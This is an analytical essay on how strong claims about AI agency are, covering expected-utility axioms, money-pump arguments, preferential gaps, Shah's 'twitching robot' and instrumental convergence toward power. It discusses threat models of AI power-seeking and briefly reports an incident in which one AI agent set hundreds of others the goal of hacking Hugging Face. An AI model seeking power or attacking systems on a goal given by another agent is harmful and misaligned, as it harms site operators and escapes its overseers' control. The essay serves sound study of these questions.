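# Impossible, required or likely: the strength of claims in debates about AI agency

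## What it means to call an outcome impossible, required, selected for or probable

Debates about AI agency concern whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems will behave as agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Some researchers fear that capable agents would seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal. Others doubt this argument. Both sides draw on theorems about rational choice, claims about what training favours and forecasts of what companies will build. These three kinds of claim support conclusions of very different strength.

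People use the sentence "advanced AI will pursue long-range goals" to make at least four claims. Some who reject it hold a fifth, that it is impossible for advanced AI to pursue such goals.

| Strength | What the speaker claims | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | At least one advanced AI system that satisfies the stated assumptions pursues long-range goals. | One example, built or fully described | A proof that there can be no such system |
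| Selected for | Training, or competition between companies, makes such systems more common than they would otherwise be. | A comparison in which the process raises their share | A comparison in which their share stays level or falls |
| Probable | Given everything known about the systems people will build, those systems will very likely pursue long-range goals. | Nothing conclusive in advance; evidence can raise the probability | Nothing conclusive in advance; evidence can lower it |
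| Required | Every advanced AI system that satisfies the stated assumptions pursues long-range goals. | A valid proof from those assumptions | One system that satisfies them and has no such goals |
| Impossible | No advanced AI system that satisfies the stated assumptions pursues long-range goals. | A valid proof from those assumptions | One example |

Forecasts are hard to check because someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance expects such events not to happen one time in ten. A single failure therefore does not show that the number was wrong. It would count heavily against the forecaster if half the events in a long record of such forecasts did not happen, or if the forecaster had overlooked a piece of evidence.

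The sentence also leaves open how many systems it covers. If each of a hundred systems independently has a 1 percent chance of pursuing long-range goals, then any given system probably won't, but the chance that at least one will is about 63 percent. Two people who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether "advanced AI" will pursue such goals if one means a given system and the other means at least one of the hundred.

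### How the strengths relate

A theorem gives its conclusion probability 1 only if its assumptions hold. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. When every premise of a valid argument has probability 1, so does the conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains. A statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability, and the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can be as large as the sum of its premises' uncertainties, but no larger. If three premises each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises the maximum to 4/11.

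That ceiling describes the worst case, since a conclusion can also be true for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument. Write *A* for "the theorem's assumptions hold" and *C* for its conclusion. Then

P(*C*) = P(*A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*C* given not *A*).

Even a flawless proof guarantees only that the conclusion is at least as probable as the assumptions. If the assumptions have a probability of 0.7, the conclusion has a probability between 0.7 and 1. If they have a probability of 0.05, the conclusion's probability could be anywhere between 0.05 and 1, which is almost no information.

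An outcome that is not required can still have any probability. No law requires twenty tosses of a fair coin to include a head, but they will in all but about one case in a million. Tarsney writes that it is debated, and not at all obvious, whether an AI system with enough cognitive ability *must* be an agent. But people seem likely to *choose* to build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. Someone who accepts both statements expects AI systems to be agents without claiming that they must be.

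An outcome can have a probability of exactly 1 without being required. Suppose someone picks a point at random on a line one metre long. The chance of hitting the exact midpoint is zero and the chance of missing it is 1, but the pick could still land there. Tarsney's mathematics relies on this distinction. Tarsney gives probability zero to agents that value every outcome equally, and notes in a footnote that one could also call such agents impossible, though the results do not need that stronger assumption.

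A single example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. The incident refutes the claim that AI agents can never act on a goal that no human gave them. It doesn't show how often they do so, because that would require knowing how many other groups of agents worked under similar conditions and did nothing of the kind.

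"Selected for" is the easiest of these claims to overrate, because a pressure can be real and still too weak to matter. Population geneticists can calculate when this happens from two numbers. A mutation's selective advantage, *s*, measures how much it helps its carriers reproduce, and the effective population size, *N*ₑ, is roughly the number of individuals that breed. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, chance dominates the fate of a mutation when *N*ₑ × *s* is below 1, and selection decides it when the product is above 1. With an advantage of one part in ten thousand, the product is 0.1 in a population of a thousand, so the mutation spreads or vanishes largely by luck. In a population of a million, the same advantage gives a product of 100, and selection prevails. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* describes a similar limit for harmful variants,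 which selection cannot remove unless their disadvantage exceeds the power of random drift.

To forecast an outcome from selection pressure, we need to know how strong the pressure is and have something to compare it with. A training method that makes a trait ten times as common has selected for it strongly, but if the trait began in one system in ten thousand, it is still found in only one in a thousand. A trait can also be probable without any selection, because engineers put it there on purpose.

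### Policies, goals and rewards

To illustrate why goals matter, Levine gives the example of a drone that could deliver either a pizza or a bomb. We can use the pizza drone to explain the other terms too.

A *world state* is a snapshot, such as the drone above a doorstep at 7.15 with a warm pizza. A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions, from the oven to the flight home. (Levine uses "history" only for what an agent has seen and done so far, and calls the complete sequence a "trajectory".) The drone's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in every situation, including those it never meets.

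A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent preferences among them. For example, a hot pizza on the doorstep might get 1, a lukewarm one 0.8 and a lost one 0. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A short route over a windy river, with a 90 percent chance of a hot delivery and a 10 percent chance of losing the pizza, has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A slow route that always ends in a lukewarm delivery has an expected utility of 0.8, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the river route. Outcomes may be states or entire histories, so a delivery drone's utility function could in principle depend only on the exact path it flies.

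An agent is *coherent* if its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. These axioms rule out, for example, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A *coherence argument* is an argument that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms can be led into a loss it could have avoided.

Most modern AI systems get their policy from *training* rather than from developers writing it out. Developers start with a network that has many adjustable numbers, let it produce outputs, grade the outputs, and change the numbers so that well-graded behaviour becomes more common. In reinforcement learning, the form of training that matters most here, the scoring rule is called the *reward function*. It might give the drone one point for every delivery within twenty minutes. The reward function developers use can differ from the system's utility function, which describes what the system itself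 prefers. Levine warns that agents trained on a reward function often do not adopt it as their own goal, especially once they work in surroundings unlike those of their training. A drone trained in a town where every customer had a red door might learn to head for red doors.

*Goal-directedness* is the least settled word in the vocabulary, and no formal definition of it has won general agreement. Here it means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, as in Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. It comes in degrees. A thermostat pursues a temperature in some thin sense, a chess engine plans many moves towards checkmate, and a person may pursue an aim for decades. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats the questions of whether a system pursues goals, and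 which ones, as foundational for predicting and governing advanced AI. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that goal-directedness can be an objective measure and holds that the term only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. This affects every row of the table above, because two observers who disagree about what counts as pursuing a goal can watch the same machine and disagree about whether it is an example.

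*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that the same means serve a wide range of final goals. For example, having a charged battery and avoiding being shot down help a drone whether it delivers pizzas, delivers parcels or takes photographs. The standard examples of such means are survival and resources, which many writers group together as power.

### The chain from rational choice to behaviour

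These terms fit together into a line of thought that runs from abstract rationality to actual machines:

1. An advanced AI system avoids sure losses.
2. It therefore maximises expected utility.
3. It therefore pursues goals, in the sense of steering towards certain outcomes.
4. It therefore seeks power, as a means to those goals.
5. It does so even after the kinds of training that developers use.
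6. It does so in practice, in the systems that people build and put to work.

Few authors defend the whole chain, and its steps are of different kinds. Mathematics can bear on the step from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. Whether companies will deploy systems that seek power depends on engineering, money and regulation, so a theorem alone cannot settle it.

Small doubts add up along such a chain. If statement 1 is true and each of the five steps after it holds with probability 0.9, given everything before it, the chain supports its last statement with a probability of about 0.59. This is a lower bound, because the last statement can also be reached without every earlier step. For example, a company that sets out to build a system with long-range goals can arrive at statement 3 without relying on statements 1 and 2.

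### Words that hide a change of strength

Several ordinary words let a speaker shift between stronger and weaker claims without noticing. "Implies" is the most likely to mislead. In mathematics, premises imply a conclusion if the conclusion holds in every case where they do. In conversation, the word can mean only that something is likely, as when people say that dark clouds imply rain. In Grace's title, coherence arguments *imply* a force, which is a claim about pressure. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page with Grace as its primary author, states that the arguments do not imply that advanced AI systems must be coherent or goal-directed. It then states that they do appear to suggest some pressure in that direction, possibly too weak to matter much of the time. The two texts agree, but a reader who takes "imply" in the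 same sense throughout will think they conflict.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's much-quoted definition of instrumental convergence also uses the word "implying", to connect the claim that certain means are useful with the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims from each other and from the stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

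"Must" can describe a necessary connection between two properties without implying that anything has to have either property. Bachelors must be unmarried, and John is a bachelor, but it does not follow that John cannot marry. Similarly, "if a system satisfies the axioms, it must maximise expected utility" does not imply that any particular machine has to maximise expected utility, because the machine may not satisfy the axioms or may stop satisfying them. In everyday speech, "must" often marks only an inference from evidence, as in "the train must have left by now".

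"Tends to" can mean that something pushes toward an outcome or that the outcome usually happens. In the first sense, a river tends to wear away its banks even in a year when engineers have lined them with concrete. In the second, a bus that tends to be late is late on most days. Grace makes this distinction about incentives, writing that to say there is an incentive for something, other things equal, "is not to say that it will happen".

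In Tarsney, a "default" tendency is one shared by agents with most possible final goals, so long as they choose sensible means. This is more technical than the ordinary meaning of "by default", which suggests what happens if nobody intervenes. Tarsney lists as a separate premise that developers would find such a tendency hard to train away.

Tarsney defines "convergent" at three strengths. Imagine an agent with randomly generated goals that must choose between two options, one of which gives it more power in some specified sense. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option, even if the probability is only 51 percent. It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. These probabilities are all calculated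 over randomly generated goals, so even absolute convergence doesn't predict what real systems will do without an account of the goals they have.

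## From avoiding sure losses to maximising expected utility

An agent that avoids sure losses never pays for something it could have kept for free. Maximising expected utility is far more demanding, because a single scale of numbers has to account for all the agent's choices, including choices between gambles. Writers on AI safety often treat the second property as a mathematical consequence of the first. They usually cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay by one of the field's early researchers. Yudkowsky calls a strategy *dominated* when another available strategy does strictly better. He claims that fitting the expected-utility description is required for avoiding such strategies, since failing to fit it "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies".

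### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematics goes back to John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, who published their theorem in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The theorem uses four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. (It may like them equally.)
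- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers L to M, it still prefers L when the same chance of getting N instead hangs over both options.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is better than M, and some other gamble between them is worse than M.

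Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if

Σ L(*ω*) *u*(*ω*) ≥ Σ M(*ω*) *u*(*ω*),

where L(*ω*) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome *ω*, and the sums run over all outcomes.

The pizza drone example shows where the utility numbers come from. We can set the utility of a hot pizza at 1 and that of a lost one at 0. If the drone likes a lukewarm pizza for certain as much as a gamble with an 80 percent chance of a hot pizza and a 20 percent chance of a lost one, then a lukewarm pizza has a utility of 0.8. The scale is arbitrary. As Levine notes, multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant changes nothing, so 60, 50 and 10 describe this drone as well as 1, 0.8 and 0 do.

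This theorem does not involve losses, so anyone who starts from the premise that an agent avoids sure losses needs a further argument that breaking an axiom leads to a loss.

### Three pence a round

The classic argument is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It holds an apple. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The agent accepts each time and is back to holding an apple, but three pence poorer, and the trader can start another round. No utility function fits this agent, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple.

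*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* sets out the obvious objection that this agent treats each trade as the last it will ever make. Gustafsson (2022) accepts the point in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosopher's book-length defence of the axioms. An agent that knows all the offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. If it took the banana, it would go on to buy the apple, and so end up with an apple and three pence less. It would rather keep the cherry, so it stops after one trade, having paid a penny for a fruit it prefers to the one it had.

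Gustafsson repairs the pump by moving the payment to the front. The trader now offers to leave the agent alone with its apple for a penny. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer a banana for the apple, and if it refuses that too, a cherry. The agent would accept the cherry at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between a banana and a cherry, and the agent would take the banana. That makes the first offer a choice between a banana and an apple that costs a penny, so the agent pays the penny. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept the apple for free. The pump depends on the agent's foresight, so foresight doesn't protect against it.

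Yudkowsky uses an experiment, the Allais paradox, to build a money pump for people who violate independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Yet most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million, although the only change is that both chances have halved. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone with these preferences plays at all, and a switch, currently set to the certain million, decides which prize they play for. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back. They end up two pennies poorer than if they had left the switch alone, or one penny poorer if they lose the toss.

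An agent can suffer these losses even when no trader is exploiting it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If it buys the transplant and turns down the machine, it saves fewer people for more money.

### What the cited theorems leave out

So breaking *some* axioms in *some* ways leads to losses. Yudkowsky's "always" is a stronger claim, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports it. Thornley checked whether each result that writers on AI had cited establishes what the argument needs, which is that any agent that doesn't fit the expected-utility description is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

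| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when they fit an expected-utility function. | Any link to losses |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar conclusions from other axioms. Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. | Any link to losses |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities. | Any link to losses or to preferences |
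| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can sell an agent bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero. | A proof for agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive, since the theorem assumes they are neither |

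The last row matters most, because Yudkowsky names the complete class theorem as the real argument behind the essay and admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He also concedes in a footnote that the essay contains no real coherence theorem, only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". The essay's conclusion is also qualified, since it concerns how an advanced AI might look to us "by default" and "at least approximately". Thornley traces the unqualified version to an older source, a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities and, on Thornley's reading, overlooked completeness.

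### An agent with gaps in its preferences

An agent that faces two options has to do something, but it can pick one without ranking them, so having to choose doesn't make its preferences complete. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. But someone offered either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even when the egg comes with a dollar. If they valued the two equally, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls a lack of preference that survives such an improvement a *preferential gap*. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

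This agent can be money-pumped too. It prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A-minus) and can't rank the album (B) against either. It starts with A and knows that a trader will offer B for A and then A-minus for B. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it might make both and lose a dollar for nothing.

The agent might make both swaps, but its preferences don't require it to. In the fruit cycle the agent's preferences lead it to make every trade, whereas here it can decline either swap without giving up anything it prefers. Thornley therefore proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, the agent has turned down A. A-minus is worse than A, so it keeps the album. Its preferences are as incomplete as before, and it has lost nothing.

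Thornley proves that the rule can never force the agent to act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. Because it looked ahead, it would have turned down A only if at least one of B and C was not worse than A. Now suppose B is worse than A, so the rule tells the agent to take C. Taking C would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, which is impossible because B and C cannot both be worse than A.

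The researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested a simpler rule, under which the agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. That also stops the agent from ending with A-minus, but it fails when the trader offers the album for the egg and then an egg plus a dollar for the album. The agent refuses the first swap, so it never gets the egg plus a dollar. Thornley's rule, read literally, concerns only options the agent has already turned down, so here the agent must also plan ahead and avoid any plan whose result is worse than another plan's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that Petersen worked out a formal choice rule in 2023 that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

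An agent can also violate continuity and still avoid sure losses. Suppose a drone always takes the route with the lowest chance of injuring someone and considers the pizza's temperature only to break ties. It prefers a lukewarm pizza to any gamble between a hot pizza and an injury, however good the odds, so it violates continuity. But it ranks every pair of lotteries, has no cyclic preferences and has no reason to abandon a plan halfway, so a trader can't pump it for money. Gustafsson offers money pumps for the other three axioms, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump. The drone departs only mildly from expected utility, because it still maximises two expected scores, one after the other.

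### What rationality demands and what machines will do

Gustafsson's answer to the agent with gaps rests on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Taking A-minus rather than B is then permissible, since the agent doesn't prefer B and can no longer get the original egg. But making both swaps is irrational, so the first must be the mistake. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires keeping A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B, and uses this requirement to construct a pump in which the agent's preferences compel the loss.

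The principle has some appeal. Someone who finishes a bad meal because they have paid for it is basing a present choice on an option they have lost, and most of us call that a mistake. But the agent with the album has no preference between its remaining options, so it gives up nothing by choosing between them based on the past.

More importantly for AI, Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rational agents *ought* to prefer, while the argument about AI needs a prediction of what advanced systems *will* prefer. Thornley points out that this prediction requires a different premise, that an advanced system's choices won't depend on options it can no longer reach. A system with a record of its past offers and a reason to consult it would violate that premise, whether or not philosophers judged the system rational. Thornley takes no position on what rationality demands, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues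 conclude that rational agents need not have complete preferences.

Gustafsson's argument for transitivity relies on completeness, his argument for independence relies on both, and his argument for continuity relies on all three. Someone who rejects the money pump for completeness therefore can't simply accept the book's other arguments. A narrower argument against cyclic preferences still works, because Gustafsson's pump with upfront payment doesn't assume that the agent can rank all options.

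### Replies to Thornley

Some of the disagreement is about what "coherence theorem" means. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI, uses the term both for results about dominated strategies and for results that map consistent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure. In that looser sense von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a coherence theorem, and Levine calls it one. Thornley doesn't object to the looser usage. But adopting it doesn't repair the argument, because their theorem still doesn't connect avoiding losses with maximising expected utility.

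A more substantial reply is that completeness is a reasonable thing to expect. One commenter on Thornley's post challenged critics to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that doesn't seem very dumb. Another suggested three: a system for which ranking everything would take too many resources, a system that copies human values along with their gaps, and a system that falls back on a default action in unfamiliar situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a reason to build in gaps deliberately. An assistant that compares all its possible tasks on one scale has an incentive to steer its user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy, which it would not have if it ranked outcomes only within each task. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

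The gaps may also close by themselves. An agent that follows Thornley's rule swaps the egg for the album once and then refuses the poorer egg, so an observer who first sees it after the swap might conclude that it prefers the album. After years of such choices, its behaviour could look complete even if its preferences are not. Thornley called such worries great points and left them open. Even if this happens, it only helps predict how an old agent will treat options like those it has already faced.

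Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proved a small theorem that doesn't involve traders. In their setting, an agent always knows which state the world is in, the result of each action is certain, and only the final state has any value. For example, a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other at each step, but its policy is always to stay put. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there although it could have ended in the hall, so its policy is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as valuable as the hall. If it starts in the hall, the hall must be at least as valuable as the kitchen. The same applies to every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only in the trivial case where all rooms are equally valuable. Wentworth and Lorell show that the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case are exactly those whose choices contradict each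 other in a way that links all the final states.

The theorem answers people who think coherence is only about swindlers, and it extends to policies that are nearly optimal. It also has limits, some of which were stated when it was presented. The proof fails if the agent is unsure what state the world is in. It also requires that only the final state has value. If rewards along the way can be chosen freely, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards, by a construction that Rohin Shah popularised. A reader commenting on the toy theorem objected that it assumes values over outcomes, which a coherence theorem is supposed to derive. The robot example shows why this matters. If the robot can't rank the rooms against one another, staying put never leaves it in a room it likes less than another, so it loses nothing. Its policy fits no interesting utility function but is still not dominated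 by the robot's own standards.

### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

The prediction could still come true without a theorem. Levine suggests that competition may, over time, select for agents that look like maximisers, because agents with circular preferences pay to go round the circle and end up poorer. Training that penalises circular trades could do the same. But this is only a reason to expect circular preferences to disappear. An agent that has gaps in its preferences and remembers what it turned down doesn't end up poorer, so this kind of competition doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

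The philosopher Adam Bales asked in 2023 whether AI systems will in fact avoid exploitation. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise the answer, behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have large drawbacks for an agent and bring it only limited benefits. One drawback is the computation required. They cite a 2022 result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no practical method can find choices that satisfy the axioms, so an agent with such a utility function has to approximate. A system that would lose a penny a year to inconsistency, and would need a second data centre to avoid it, does better to lose the penny. Yudkowsky also allows for this in his essay, and adds that if the remaining mistakes are too subtle for humans to spot, the system will still look coherent to us. AI Impacts observes that coherence arguments don't apply to a system that has no preferences for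 its choices to thwart.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent that satisfies the four axioms must fit an expected-utility function. But statement 2 of the chain does not have to follow from statement 1, because an agent with an egg, an album and a good memory can avoid sure losses without maximising anything. The money pumps support a claim about selection: preference cycles and wasteful exchange rates will become rarer where systems keep facing the same trade-offs and waste puts them at a disadvantage. They do not show how strong that selection pressure is.

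## From maximising expected utility to pursuing goals

Suppose that a system satisfies all four axioms and so maximises expected utility. Statement 3 of the chain adds that it pursues goals, in the sense of steering towards certain outcomes. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this doesn't follow from maximising expected utility, because every policy maximises some utility function, including policies that nobody would describe as pursuing anything.

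### A utility function for every policy

Take any policy. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* a possible next action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, and nothing can score more.

A simple example is a device that moves left or right three times. Its moves look random, but it reads them from a list printed at the factory: left, right, right. The formula gives a point for each move that matches the list. Of the eight possible sequences, left-right-right scores 3, three others score 2, another three score 1, and right-left-left scores 0. The device always scores 3, so it maximises this function. A policy for the device picks left or right in each of seven situations (the start, two possible situations after one move and four after two). That makes 2⁷ = 128 policies, and each of them,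 however complicated, maximises some utility function.

If the device tosses a coin for each move instead of following a list, we can still say after a run that it achieved the highest possible utility, by assigning 1 to the sequence that occurred and 0 to the other seven. The next run will probably produce a different sequence and need a different function. Such a function doesn't make the device a maximiser of expected utility before the run. If only left-right-right is worth 1, the coin-tossing device has an expected utility of 1/8, while a device that always moves left, right, right has an expected utility of 1. The coin-tossing device maximises expected utility in advance only if all eight sequences are equally valuable. But a function that values them all equally is still a utility function, so even this device can be described as maximising expected utility.

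One reader of Shah's post had long called a utility function fitted after the fact a "Texas sharpshooter utility function", after the marksman who paints the target around the bullet hole. Another complained that we need to know what the agent will do before we can assign the utilities, so the utilities play no part in its choices. Both are right, and Shah would agree. If we can always find a utility function afterwards, knowing that a system has one doesn't help us predict what it will do.

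The formula needs a small fix if the agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the listed moves shut the device down after three steps, while one wrong move at the start would keep it running for a hundred. If each matching move earns one point, the wrong move could lead to 99 points instead of 3. A researcher whose published version of the construction predates Shah's pointed out the fix, which is to score every step after the first wrong move as 0.

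Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is still useful. Shah describes it as a way to summarise choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if an agent's preferences are consistent, a ranked list of the ten is enough to give its choice in every pair. Allowing gambles over those outcomes creates infinitely many options, and the theorem shows that ten numbers are still enough, though it doesn't restrict what the numbers are. To show how little this tells us about danger, Shah imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. In that world, the axioms require little more than that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. That requirement alone seems too weak to show that a machine will take over the world.

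### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches, which could be a random number generator wired to some motors. A money pump only works on an agent that wants the swaps, and the robot doesn't want anything. Someone could take its battery, but the robot has no standards by which that would be a loss.

A reader objected that the robot might seize resources to protect itself, since it can't twitch once it is broken. Shah agrees that a superintelligent robot that tried to maximise its twitching would be a threat. But this robot's motors are driven by random numbers, so it isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down on Tuesday, the utility function we construct for it gives the top score to a breakdown on Tuesday.

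Shah argues that the robot could be intelligent, at least in principle. It might contain an excellent model of the world, and even work out how to bring about various outcomes, without any of this affecting its motors. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But the theorem assumes nothing about what people would build, so one possible robot is enough to refute the claim that maximising expected utility *requires* having goals.

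Shah does expect a machine to pursue goals most of the time if it stores a utility function and consults it before acting, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to favour recognisable outcomes. "It maximises expected utility" can mean that a machine calculates expected utility, as this one does, or only that it behaves as if it did, like the twitching robot. The theorem supports only the second, weaker claim.

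The researcher who had noticed the problem with running times thought that physics might rule out many of the goalless policies. A table that lists a separate response to every situation needs seven entries for three left-or-right moves, but for 270 moves it needs more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Real machines must therefore generate their behaviour from a much shorter procedure, and perhaps short procedures for intelligent behaviour tend to involve goals. Shah replied that a short procedure can also generate the twitching robot's behaviour.

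Fernandez makes better use of brevity in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposing that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximiser. The easiest way to predict a chess program is usually to ask what we would do to win. But a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot as well as one that models the whole world and looks up which twitch has the highest utility, and it is shorter. So the robot maximises a utility function without being goal-directed, as Shah claimed, and Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound.

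The proposal has problems as a warning sign. Shah pointed out that many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Someone in the same discussion replied that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes, so a mouse can be goal-directed and harmless. Another commenter noted that to apply the test to a new AI design, we would first have to work out how it behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives people. Fernandez also expects that our best model of most systems more intelligent than us will be a maximiser, or something close. That may well be true, but it is a forecast, and Fernandez left the argument for it to another post.

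### What counts as an outcome

Shah's construction easily gives the device and the robot utility functions because it lets utility depend on the entire history. If utility can depend only on world states, the axioms exclude much more behaviour. The AI researcher Richard Ngo compares the two cases in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only the traveller's location and money matter, the trip is like the fruit cycle, and the traveller has wasted $150. If the whole journey matters, the traveller may value the round trip itself enough to pay for it.

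Yudkowsky treats circular travel as a mistake, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky has preferences over states in mind. But no theorem requires an agent's preferences to be over states, and many human preferences aren't. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book in every year of the next thousand. No one could tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether the author had succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises also care about how a state came about.

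World states can also be described in so much detail that the axioms rule out no behaviour. The traveller comes home older and with new memories, so strictly speaking they never return to the state they left. We would normally call someone inconsistent if they refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, but the second offer leads to a different outcome, in which they have an ice cream *and* remember refusing one. Philosophers call drawing such distinctions fine individuation, and it can be used to explain away any apparent inconsistency. In practice we ignore such details, but the axioms don't specify which ones to ignore.

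A commenter on Ngo's essay proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world, such as evolution or a company's training method, is likely to distinguish between them. No such process is likely to distinguish between different orders of a robot's twitches. Under this rule, then, no utility function could single out the order that occurred, which blocks Shah's construction. Ngo replied that the proposal relies on facts about which goals our world favours, and that coherence arguments add little once those facts are available. Ngo later lost confidence in the details of the essay's definitions but stood by its general argument.

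The choice of outcomes also affects the common fear that a utility function that is even slightly wrong would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives every history either 1 or 0, and by mistake gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst the mistake can lead to is a sore toe. The fear makes sense for systems with goals, where the error is in a broad concept, such as what people value, that the system then pursues wherever it can.

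### Choices the system never faces

One reviewer of Shah's post called it "wildly misleading" to say that we can rationalise all behaviour as maximising expected utility. The reviewer argued that such rationalisations work less well once we specify what a system would do in situations that don't arise, which we can often do quite well in practice.

The three-move device shows why. Suppose we could offer it a choice between any two of its eight sequences, without the offer counting as part of the outcome. If its choices ran in a circle, as in the fruit trades, no assignment of numbers to sequences would fit them. There are about 268 million possible sets of choices across the 28 pairs, and only 40,320 of them, about one in 6,700, form a consistent ranking. So the axioms exclude almost every possible set of choices here, even though the outcomes are complete histories. But a single run of the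 device reveals only one sequence and none of these choices.

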